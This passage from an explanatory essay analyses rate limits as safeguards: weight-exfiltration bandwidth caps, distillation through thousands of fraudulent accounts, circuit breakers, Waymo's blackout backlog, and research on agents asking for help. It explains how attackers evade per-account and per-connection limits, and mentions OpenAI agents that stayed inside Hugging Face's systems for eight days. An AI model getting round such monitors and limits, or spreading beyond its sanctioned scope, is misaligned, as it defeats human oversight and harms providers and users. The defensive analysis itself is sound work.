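In the Hugging Face incident, monitors and staff could stop the agents only by recognising that something was wrong. A rate limit doesn't need to recognise harm. It counts requests, bytes or actions, harmful or not, so it should work just as well against an attack that nobody foresaw. It sets a ceiling on the damage:

total harm ≤ N × r × h × T

Here N is the number of identities that the limit counts separately, such as accounts or network connections, r is the number of units the limit allows each identity per hour, h is the harm per unit, and T is the number of hours until somebody responds. Suppose a messaging service allows each account 100 messages an hour, a fraudulent message costs its recipients $2 on average, and staff close a bad account within 5 hours. A fraudster with one account can do about $1,000 of damage. A fraudster with 1,000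 accounts can do about $1 million of damage without any account exceeding its limit.

Each factor is an assumption about the world:

- Identities are scarce. This fails if accounts are cheap to create, steal or rent.
- The limit covers every route, and an intruder cannot raise it.
- Each unit does no more harm than the designers expected.
- Somebody notices within the expected time, and their response ends the harm.

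Because the factors multiply, moderate errors compound. If every factor is twice its expected value, the harm can be 16 times as large.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's monitors and filters. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that weights take up so much space that a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very hard for a thief to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

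Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second. Copying them would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Ordinary customers would hardly notice this limit, because text takes up little space. If the company with a million conversations a day sends 8 kilobytes of text in each, it needs less than a tenth of a megabyte a second.

If the valuable content were a tenth of the size, the thief would need only 1.2 days. Quantisation can already cut the time to 2.9 days by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. Other secrets are so small that a bandwidth limit is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a theft in which criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 organisations. At 5 kilobytes a set, the tokens would pass through a limit of one megabyte per second in about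 ten seconds.

A delay of 11.6 days also helps only if somebody stops the theft in that time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its test. At a megabyte a second, 690 gigabytes can leave in eight days. A thief who opens ten connections, each with its own limit, can take the whole terabyte in little more than a day, so the limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic together. Anthropic still had exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in 2025 and listed reducing them as future work. It also placed sophisticated insiders and attackers working for governments outside the scope of this level of protection.

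To impose the controls, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems. That knowledge helped it detect and respond to other problems, whatever the rate limit. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

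In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. It alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to TechSpot. Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. More than 120 million of those either took place after 5 June or were missing from the letter's count.

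The averages per account are surprisingly low.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |

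These figures assume that every account was active throughout. Some probably were not, in which case the others sent more. Even so, a cap low enough to stop such campaigns would also stop ordinary customers. A programmer might reach a cap of 20 exchanges a day in a morning's work, but Alibaba's operators could have kept up their average between April and June under that cap by using 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

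Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it noticed synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. In campaigns of this kind, variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Copying was harder to detect when operators mixed it with unrelated customers' requests, as one network of more than 20,000 accounts did.

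When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. T in the harm bound therefore has to run until the provider shuts out the organisation, which can take far longer than banning an account. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse.

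The harm per exchange is also uncertain. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves the copying model. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The value of an exchange can change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Besides limiting the number of exchanges, providers can make each one less useful for training. Claude, for example, now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

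Account limits don't apply to a developer that copies a model without sending it requests. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that ordinary people used to access Claude.

### One cap for everybody, or one for each account

A cap on total traffic limits harm without counting identities, but an attacker can use up other people's share of it. Suppose the company with a million conversations a day allows each account 100, and a copier adds 5,000 accounts that all reach their limit. Demand rises to 1.5 million. If the company caps the total at 1.2 million and refuses conversations at random, the copier gets 400,000 of the 500,000 it requests each day, and legitimate customers lose 200,000 of their million.

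The company would do better to link accounts that seem to belong together and give each group a single allowance. If it links 4,500 of the copier's 5,000 accounts, the copier would still have about 50,000 conversations a day. But the limit would then depend on a classifier that recognises groups, and the classifier can make mistakes. For example, 3,000 students who share a university's network and payment account could end up with one student's allowance.

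A total cap works better for data leaving a server that stores model weights, because legitimate traffic there is small and predictable. It also suits a developer's own agents, since the developer started them all and doesn't have to guess which ones belong together.

### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when share prices have fallen by a certain percentage in a day, whether or not the sellers are right. For this to help, traders must use the pause to calm down, and the prospect of a pause must not make them sell faster.

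China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland institute, gives the rules. A move of more than 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and one of more than 7% stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January the index fell 5%. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, during the heaviest trading of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). The regulator defended the system and said the market needed time to adapt, as SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reports.

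On 7 January the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but did more harm than good.

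Economists call the suspected problem the magnet effect. After the first halt, the index could fall only two more percentage points before the market closed. Investors who might need to sell that day therefore had a reason to sell before others did, which pushed the index towards that limit.

American exchanges had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, with thresholds close to those China's regulator chose 18 years later. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator with advisers from large financial firms, recounts that a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and may have added to the selling.

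The United States now halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The 7% limit triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19. The Working Group found that the halts appeared to calm the market, and saw no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, because the market never approached it.

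This is rather weak evidence, because in three of the four cases traders had little time during the session to race towards the limit. Prices had already collapsed overnight, and those halts began within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Only the halt of 18 March followed a long decline, over about two hours. However, the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading data, which showed that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

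Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, trading activity jumps as the market nears the limit, and prices become much more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. Their data support these predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* also supports the critics, finding that the two Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

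Limits on single shares have also produced mixed results. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading cooled as shares approached their daily limits, especially when prices were falling. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that one limit can strengthen the pull of another. For a small group of shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse, one measure of the ceiling's pull was six times as large when the whole market was within 3% of its own circuit breaker.

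The magnet effect probably depends on how much traders lose by being late. In China the second halt was only two percentage points beyond the first and ended trading for the day, whereas in the United States it would have been six points beyond the first and lasted 15 minutes. If an AI provider announces a much lower quota for next week, customers and copiers could similarly rush to use the service this week.

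### Limits designed for human speed

A 15-minute halt gives people time to think, but much of the damage in an automated market can happen sooner. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, then rebounded within minutes. The drop never reached the 10% threshold for a halt, and the rules did not allow a halt at that threshold after 2:30 anyway. The Working Group notes that an automatic control at the Chicago futures exchange did pause trading in one important contract for five seconds.

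Ten years later, staff at the same exchange still imposed market-wide halts by hand, after hearing about them on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

AI agents create the same problem for limits on accounts and data. Anthropic describes intruders who used Claude to get from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If an operator's staff read alerts the next morning, its T is far too long for an attack this fast. An intruder with full control may also be able to remove the limit, unless the limit runs on equipment the intruder cannot reach.

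The number of agents matters as much as their speed. If each person or agent is limited to 100 actions an hour, one person can take 50 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new pause rule allows, but the 1,200 agents that communicated with each other in OpenAI's test could take 60,000. If the developer set a shared limit of 1,000 actions an hour for the whole test, the agents could take only 500 in total in those 30 minutes, however many joined in. A limit that tight would also slow the test badly, so the developer would need to reserve it for risky actions, such as contacting an unfamiliar server.

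### Emergencies and caps that tighten

A tight limit does the most harm in an emergency, when legitimate demand also surges. In January 2020 investors traded about a million shares a day of SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, before the market opened. On the four days with halts, they traded five to nine times as many. A cap on early trading at three times the January level would have blocked legitimate trades on all four days. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during a major fundamental shock. If shares really are worth less, a halt delays the new price and keeps people who need cash from selling.

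The same problem arises with limits on AI services and outgoing data. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse after its break-in. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day and one request per event, the work would have taken 17 days instead of hours. With a limit of one megabyte a second on outgoing data, a company would need 11.6 days to move a terabyte of its own data out of a failing data centre, as long as a thief would need to steal it.

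The effect of a fixed cap can change as conditions change. The first American circuit breaker, in 1988, stopped trading when the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. By October 1997 exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5%. Exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A data limit of one megabyte a second can likewise become less protective if engineers learn to store models in less space.

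A cap can also respond to conditions. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes halting trade when volatility, rather than price, reaches a certain level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect, perhaps because traders no longer have a fixed price to race towards.

For outgoing data, a cap that tightens unless somebody renews it can remove the response time from the harm bound. At one megabyte a second, 86.4 gigabytes can leave in a day. If the limit halves every day without approval, the total can never exceed

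86.4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 172.8 gigabytes

With a strict enough limit on outgoing data, a thief could not remove a terabyte even if nobody ever responded. Anthropic applies a related idea to model weights. A second person must approve each staff request for access, and the permission expires automatically. But people may renew a permission out of habit, or fail to renew it during an emergency, when legitimate users need it most.

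An attacker might also trigger a tighter cap on purpose to lock out everyone else. A provider can reduce this risk by reserving extra capacity for customers it has already approved, such as hospitals and security teams. This extra allowance expires after a few days.

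## Waymo's requests for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

A safeguard that relies on people has a rate limit even if nobody set one, because staff can answer only so many questions a minute. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic signals faster than staff could reply, and some of the cars waited in the road.

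### Asking before crossing

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so it stops and takes its turn. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits in place for an answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says staff usually answer promptly.

The remote workers don't drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer specific questions and the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

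Asking for confirmation at a dark intersection makes sense because a wrong guess can cause a crash, whereas a short wait does little harm. One worker for every 43 cars is enough if requests are rare and unrelated. A broken signal in Phoenix has nothing to do with one in San Francisco, so requests from the whole fleet should arrive at a fairly even rate. Researchers have proved theorems about machines that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but asking is of little use if nobody is free to answer.

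### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The blackout began with a fire at an electrical substation. The main outage started at 1:09 pm, according to the utility, PG&E (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), though Waymo detected some dark traffic signals from noon. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo reports that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their normal level and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

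Over those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or nearly two per car. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals.

Waymo cautions that not all of these stops involved dark signals. Some cars were waiting at a congested merge or behind another stopped vehicle. Waymo had said in an earlier public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

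These figures don't show how long the cars were stuck, so the 96% could include some very long waits. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first refused to give even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

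*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four and believes the true number is higher.

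The blackout also made each stalled car more harmful, because more people needed help. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. A stalled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency crews can call a Waymo hotline to have a car moved, but the blackout overloaded the hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

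The backlog of requests cannot explain every blocked road. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car out of the way, more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

### A queue with a single cause

Waymo has not published its request rates, so this example uses a hypothetical company whose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and receive an average of 40. If the requests are independent, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. More than 60 requests then arrive in only about one minute out of 830, and staff can usually clear the excess in the next minute. The chance that more than 600 arrive in ten minutes is less than one in a billion billion.

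Now a blackout raises arrivals to 90 a minute. After t minutes,

requests waiting = (90 − 60) × t

wait for a new request = requests waiting / 60

After 55 minutes, the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension of service, 1,650 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait about 27 minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue once arrivals return to 40 a minute |
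|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 | 450 | 7.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 55 | 1,650 | 27.5 minutes | 82.5 minutes |

Recovery takes longer than the surge because at normal load staff can answer only 20 extra requests a minute. The delay in San Francisco looks similar. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars were still on the streets then because they had to park or return to their depots.

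The example also shows why success in smaller outages was little evidence that the confirmation checks would work in a large one. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. If a small outage adds 15 requests a minute, the total is 55 and the staff keep up, but if a large one adds 50, they fall further behind every minute. A company that had been through only small outages would see short waits in its records and no sign that waits could reach half an hour.

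In practice, the length of the queue is limited because a car that is already waiting doesn't usually ask again. With 829 cars in the area and one open request each, at most 829 requests could have been waiting at once, and only if every car had stopped.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. A car in the middle of a jam can't move until the cars ahead do, even if staff have already answered its request. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

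### An alarm, a blackout map and what they assume

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. In the example, managers alerted after five minutes would have 150 requests waiting instead of 1,650.

The alert helps only if managers act on it, and Waymo already had signs of trouble that afternoon. At about 3 pm it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept the service running for almost three more hours. At the March hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives said PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. They also said the company had not paused service at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That protocol is a good reason to finish trips in progress, but not to accept new ones.

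The alert also depends on cars being able to send requests. If an earthquake took down the mobile network, fewer requests would reach Waymo, and the alert would not go off while cars waited for answers. Because it counts requests about dead signals, it may also miss a surge with another cause, such as flooding.

Waymo can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dead signals. This works well when the signals share a cause of failure, because one decision about the region replaces many about single intersections, but a mistake affects every car in the region at once. During the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Cars that send fewer requests have to detect such cases without human help.

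The change also assumes that most of the confirmations were unnecessary. The 7,000 crossings support this if the cars made most of them without help, but Waymo has not said how many of the crossings were first confirmed by a person.

Other changes add capacity. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking problems by urgency. According to KQED, the company could not say how many extra people it had hired. In the example, Waymo would need 50% more staff within minutes just to keep up during the blackout.

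### Whether Waymo should have foreseen it

Smart Cities Dive reports that Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". In Fortune (2025), he described it as an "operational management failure", apparently as opposed to a fault in the cars' software. Smith calls the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already urged companies and regulators to plan for emergencies that overwhelm remote staff.

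San Francisco also had an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

Waymo replies that the blackout was a "novel challenge", severe enough for the city to advise residents to stay at home. It says the commission does not need to address the event in its new rules because Waymo's cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully and the company has already made improvements. It has been more apologetic about the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper told the March hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard".

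Waymo is probably right that its records contained no blackout of this size with this many cars, so it could not have estimated how often one would happen. But it could still have worked out what would happen if several hundred cars asked for help at once. If all 829 had done so, the 70 staff on duty in February would have had about 12 requests each, even if they ignored every other city. A planning exercise could have revealed this. An October 2025 paper that Wansley co-wrote had proposed that regulators require such exercises.

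Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal. Cummings also wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A backup team would need its own power and network connections, or the same disaster could disable both teams.

### New rules and further stoppages in 2026

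California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second limit for answering calls from first responders. Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, though a car in gridlock may be unable to leave. The department can restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The summary gives no time limit for answering requests from the cars, where the December backlog began.

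San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to make disaster planning an early priority. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on disasters.

Regulators would also need to know how close remote staff normally are to capacity. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need human help. No federal standards govern the work of these remote staff.

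Driverless cars also stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March, possibly for a different reason. A traffic officer said that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis were affected, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a precaution, which led to several rear-end collisions. Baidu had still not published a detailed explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

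If Ifeng's explanation is correct, extra remote staff would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. A draft Chinese standard addresses this problem by requiring a car to control itself reasonably with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

Waymo's cars caused another jam in San Francisco on 4 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Unlike the blackout, the fireworks were scheduled in advance. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for rules requiring companies to prove through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events, according to EVwire.

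Waymo acted earlier on 18 November 2026, when it tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet and paused its Bay Area service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck together, but a single car can still block an intersection.

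## Agents that ask for help or stop when a situation is unfamiliar

When a Waymo car asks a person to confirm that it can cross at a dark traffic signal, it is using a general strategy of recognising an unusual situation, then getting help or waiting instead of guessing. Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a research programme on this idea. Because AI agents will meet situations their training did not cover, the research examines how an agent can recognise them and what it should do next. Plaut and various co-authors have proved that asking for help can keep the risk of disaster low under certain assumptions, one of which is that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In one of the programme's experiments, several standard methods for doing this were no better than asking for help at random.

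### What training data cannot settle

Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on a work surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In somebody's kitchen, it finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and all three fit the training data equally well. Better learning from the same data would not help, because the data contain no information about vases.

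The vase example is less convincing for a language model, because its training data includes plenty about vases. But the model can still face a question that only its user can answer, such as which of two saved addresses a payment should go to.

Adding vases to the training data would fix only this one case. Developers could have a person check every action, but that becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and people may be too slow to check each action before the agent takes it. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might also misjudge unfamiliar situations. Plaut therefore wants the agent to request supervision when it is unsure and to act cautiously until help arrives.

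### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and an agent trained this way learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall. It still plays skilfully, but it has learned to run right rather than to fetch the coin.

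Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut summarises, let a CoinRun agent ask for help. Once it asks, a mentor that can find the coin plays the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to ask, measuring the average score at each rate of asking. Their baseline agent asks at the start of each level with a fixed probability.

The two best rules were simple. In one, the agent asks for help when the probability it gives to its preferred move falls below a threshold, and in the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step. More elaborate anomaly detectors, including an ensemble and a method that draws a boundary around familiar data, did not beat the baseline. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test such detectors.

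*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, suggests another reason. Asking for help improved the agent's performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. In training, running right was always enough, so the agent never needed to keep track of the coin. A detector that reads only this internal state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

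Asking for help at random steps works because failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of asking at each step. If it collects the coin after 50 steps, the chance that it has asked for help is 22%. If it misses the coin and stands at the wall for 500 steps, the chance is 92%. Most requests therefore occur on levels where the agent is stuck, even though the rule doesn't detect anything unusual about those levels.

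This depends on the wall being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent after 50 steps, the chance of asking in time would be 22%, the same as in a level where the agent was about to succeed, so the rule would be little better than the baseline. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests testing a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Deleting the wrong files or paying the wrong person is more like reaching the wrong goal in that version than in the original game.

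### A guarantee against catastrophe

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every possible action and see what works, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can learn from a mentor instead. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Let μ(t) be the probability that its action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Then

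chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The total risk over the whole run therefore has to be small, not just the average risk per step.

The main theorem shows that, under three key assumptions, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor. As the number of steps T grows, the gap between their chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks for help.

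- The mentor answers every question and follows a fixed policy. The policy may be imperfect, but the guarantee is only relative to it, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then using the mentor's advice from another situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.
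- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It must be finite, and the situations must not be too concentrated on particular points.

Plaut illustrates the second assumption with X-rays. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance should place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs to know how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

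Without the third assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that every agent that asks only rarely can face a case in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would avoid. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides whether action A or B is safe, so advice about one section is useless in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least nine sections out of ten. With L = 1, a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

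### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent in the proof combines an ordinary learning method with a rule for unfamiliar situations. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each a weight. It asks the mentor some questions at random and lowers the weight of policies that would have given a different answer. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights and considers the action it recommends. If the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, the agent goes ahead, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

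The proof multiplies two limits:

extra risk ≤ number of mistakes × largest cost of a mistake

The learning method limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The rule for unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be, since the agent acts alone only when it is close to a situation in which the mentor took the same action. Plaut and colleagues also have to show that the rule doesn't lead to too many questions. Roughly, the number is limited because each question covers the situations near it, and a limited space of situations has room for only so many such areas.

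With the best balance between these limits, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+1)) and the risk each one adds shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The total extra risk therefore shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The share of steps at which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives these rates without constants or logarithms, so its figures show only how the bounds scale.

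| Numbers describing a situation | Steps | Share of steps with a question | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 52% | 27% |

When a single number describes the situation, the agent soon needs little help, but when describing it takes ten, the agent still asks for help about half the time even after a trillion steps. Most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but an agent that asks this often would hardly reduce a supervisor's work.

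### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The first theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. This can understate the harm of a mistake when actions have lasting effects. After a robot drives off a cliff, it meets only situations at the bottom, where the mentor could do no better.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead let the mentor start from the same place as the agent and follow its own path. They then compare the total reward each collects, with at most one point per step. If the agent falls off the cliff at the first step and the mentor does not, the agent also loses points at every later step.

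An agent without help or prior knowledge cannot do well by this standard. If it must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none, and it cannot go back, it can only guess. When the agent can ask a mentor, under assumptions similar to those of the first theorem, its average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both go to zero. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

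The proof separates the points the agent loses by acting worse than the mentor in its current situation from those it loses because earlier actions led it to worse situations. An agent that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the first theorem mostly stays where the mentor's path would have led. Plaut and colleagues show that

total loss ≤ (T + 1) × extra risk of catastrophe

With an extra risk of 1% over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 10,000 points out of a possible million.

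Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect anomaly detector. The CoinRun detectors were far from perfect. The agent also starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking, though Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

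### Learning with nobody to ask

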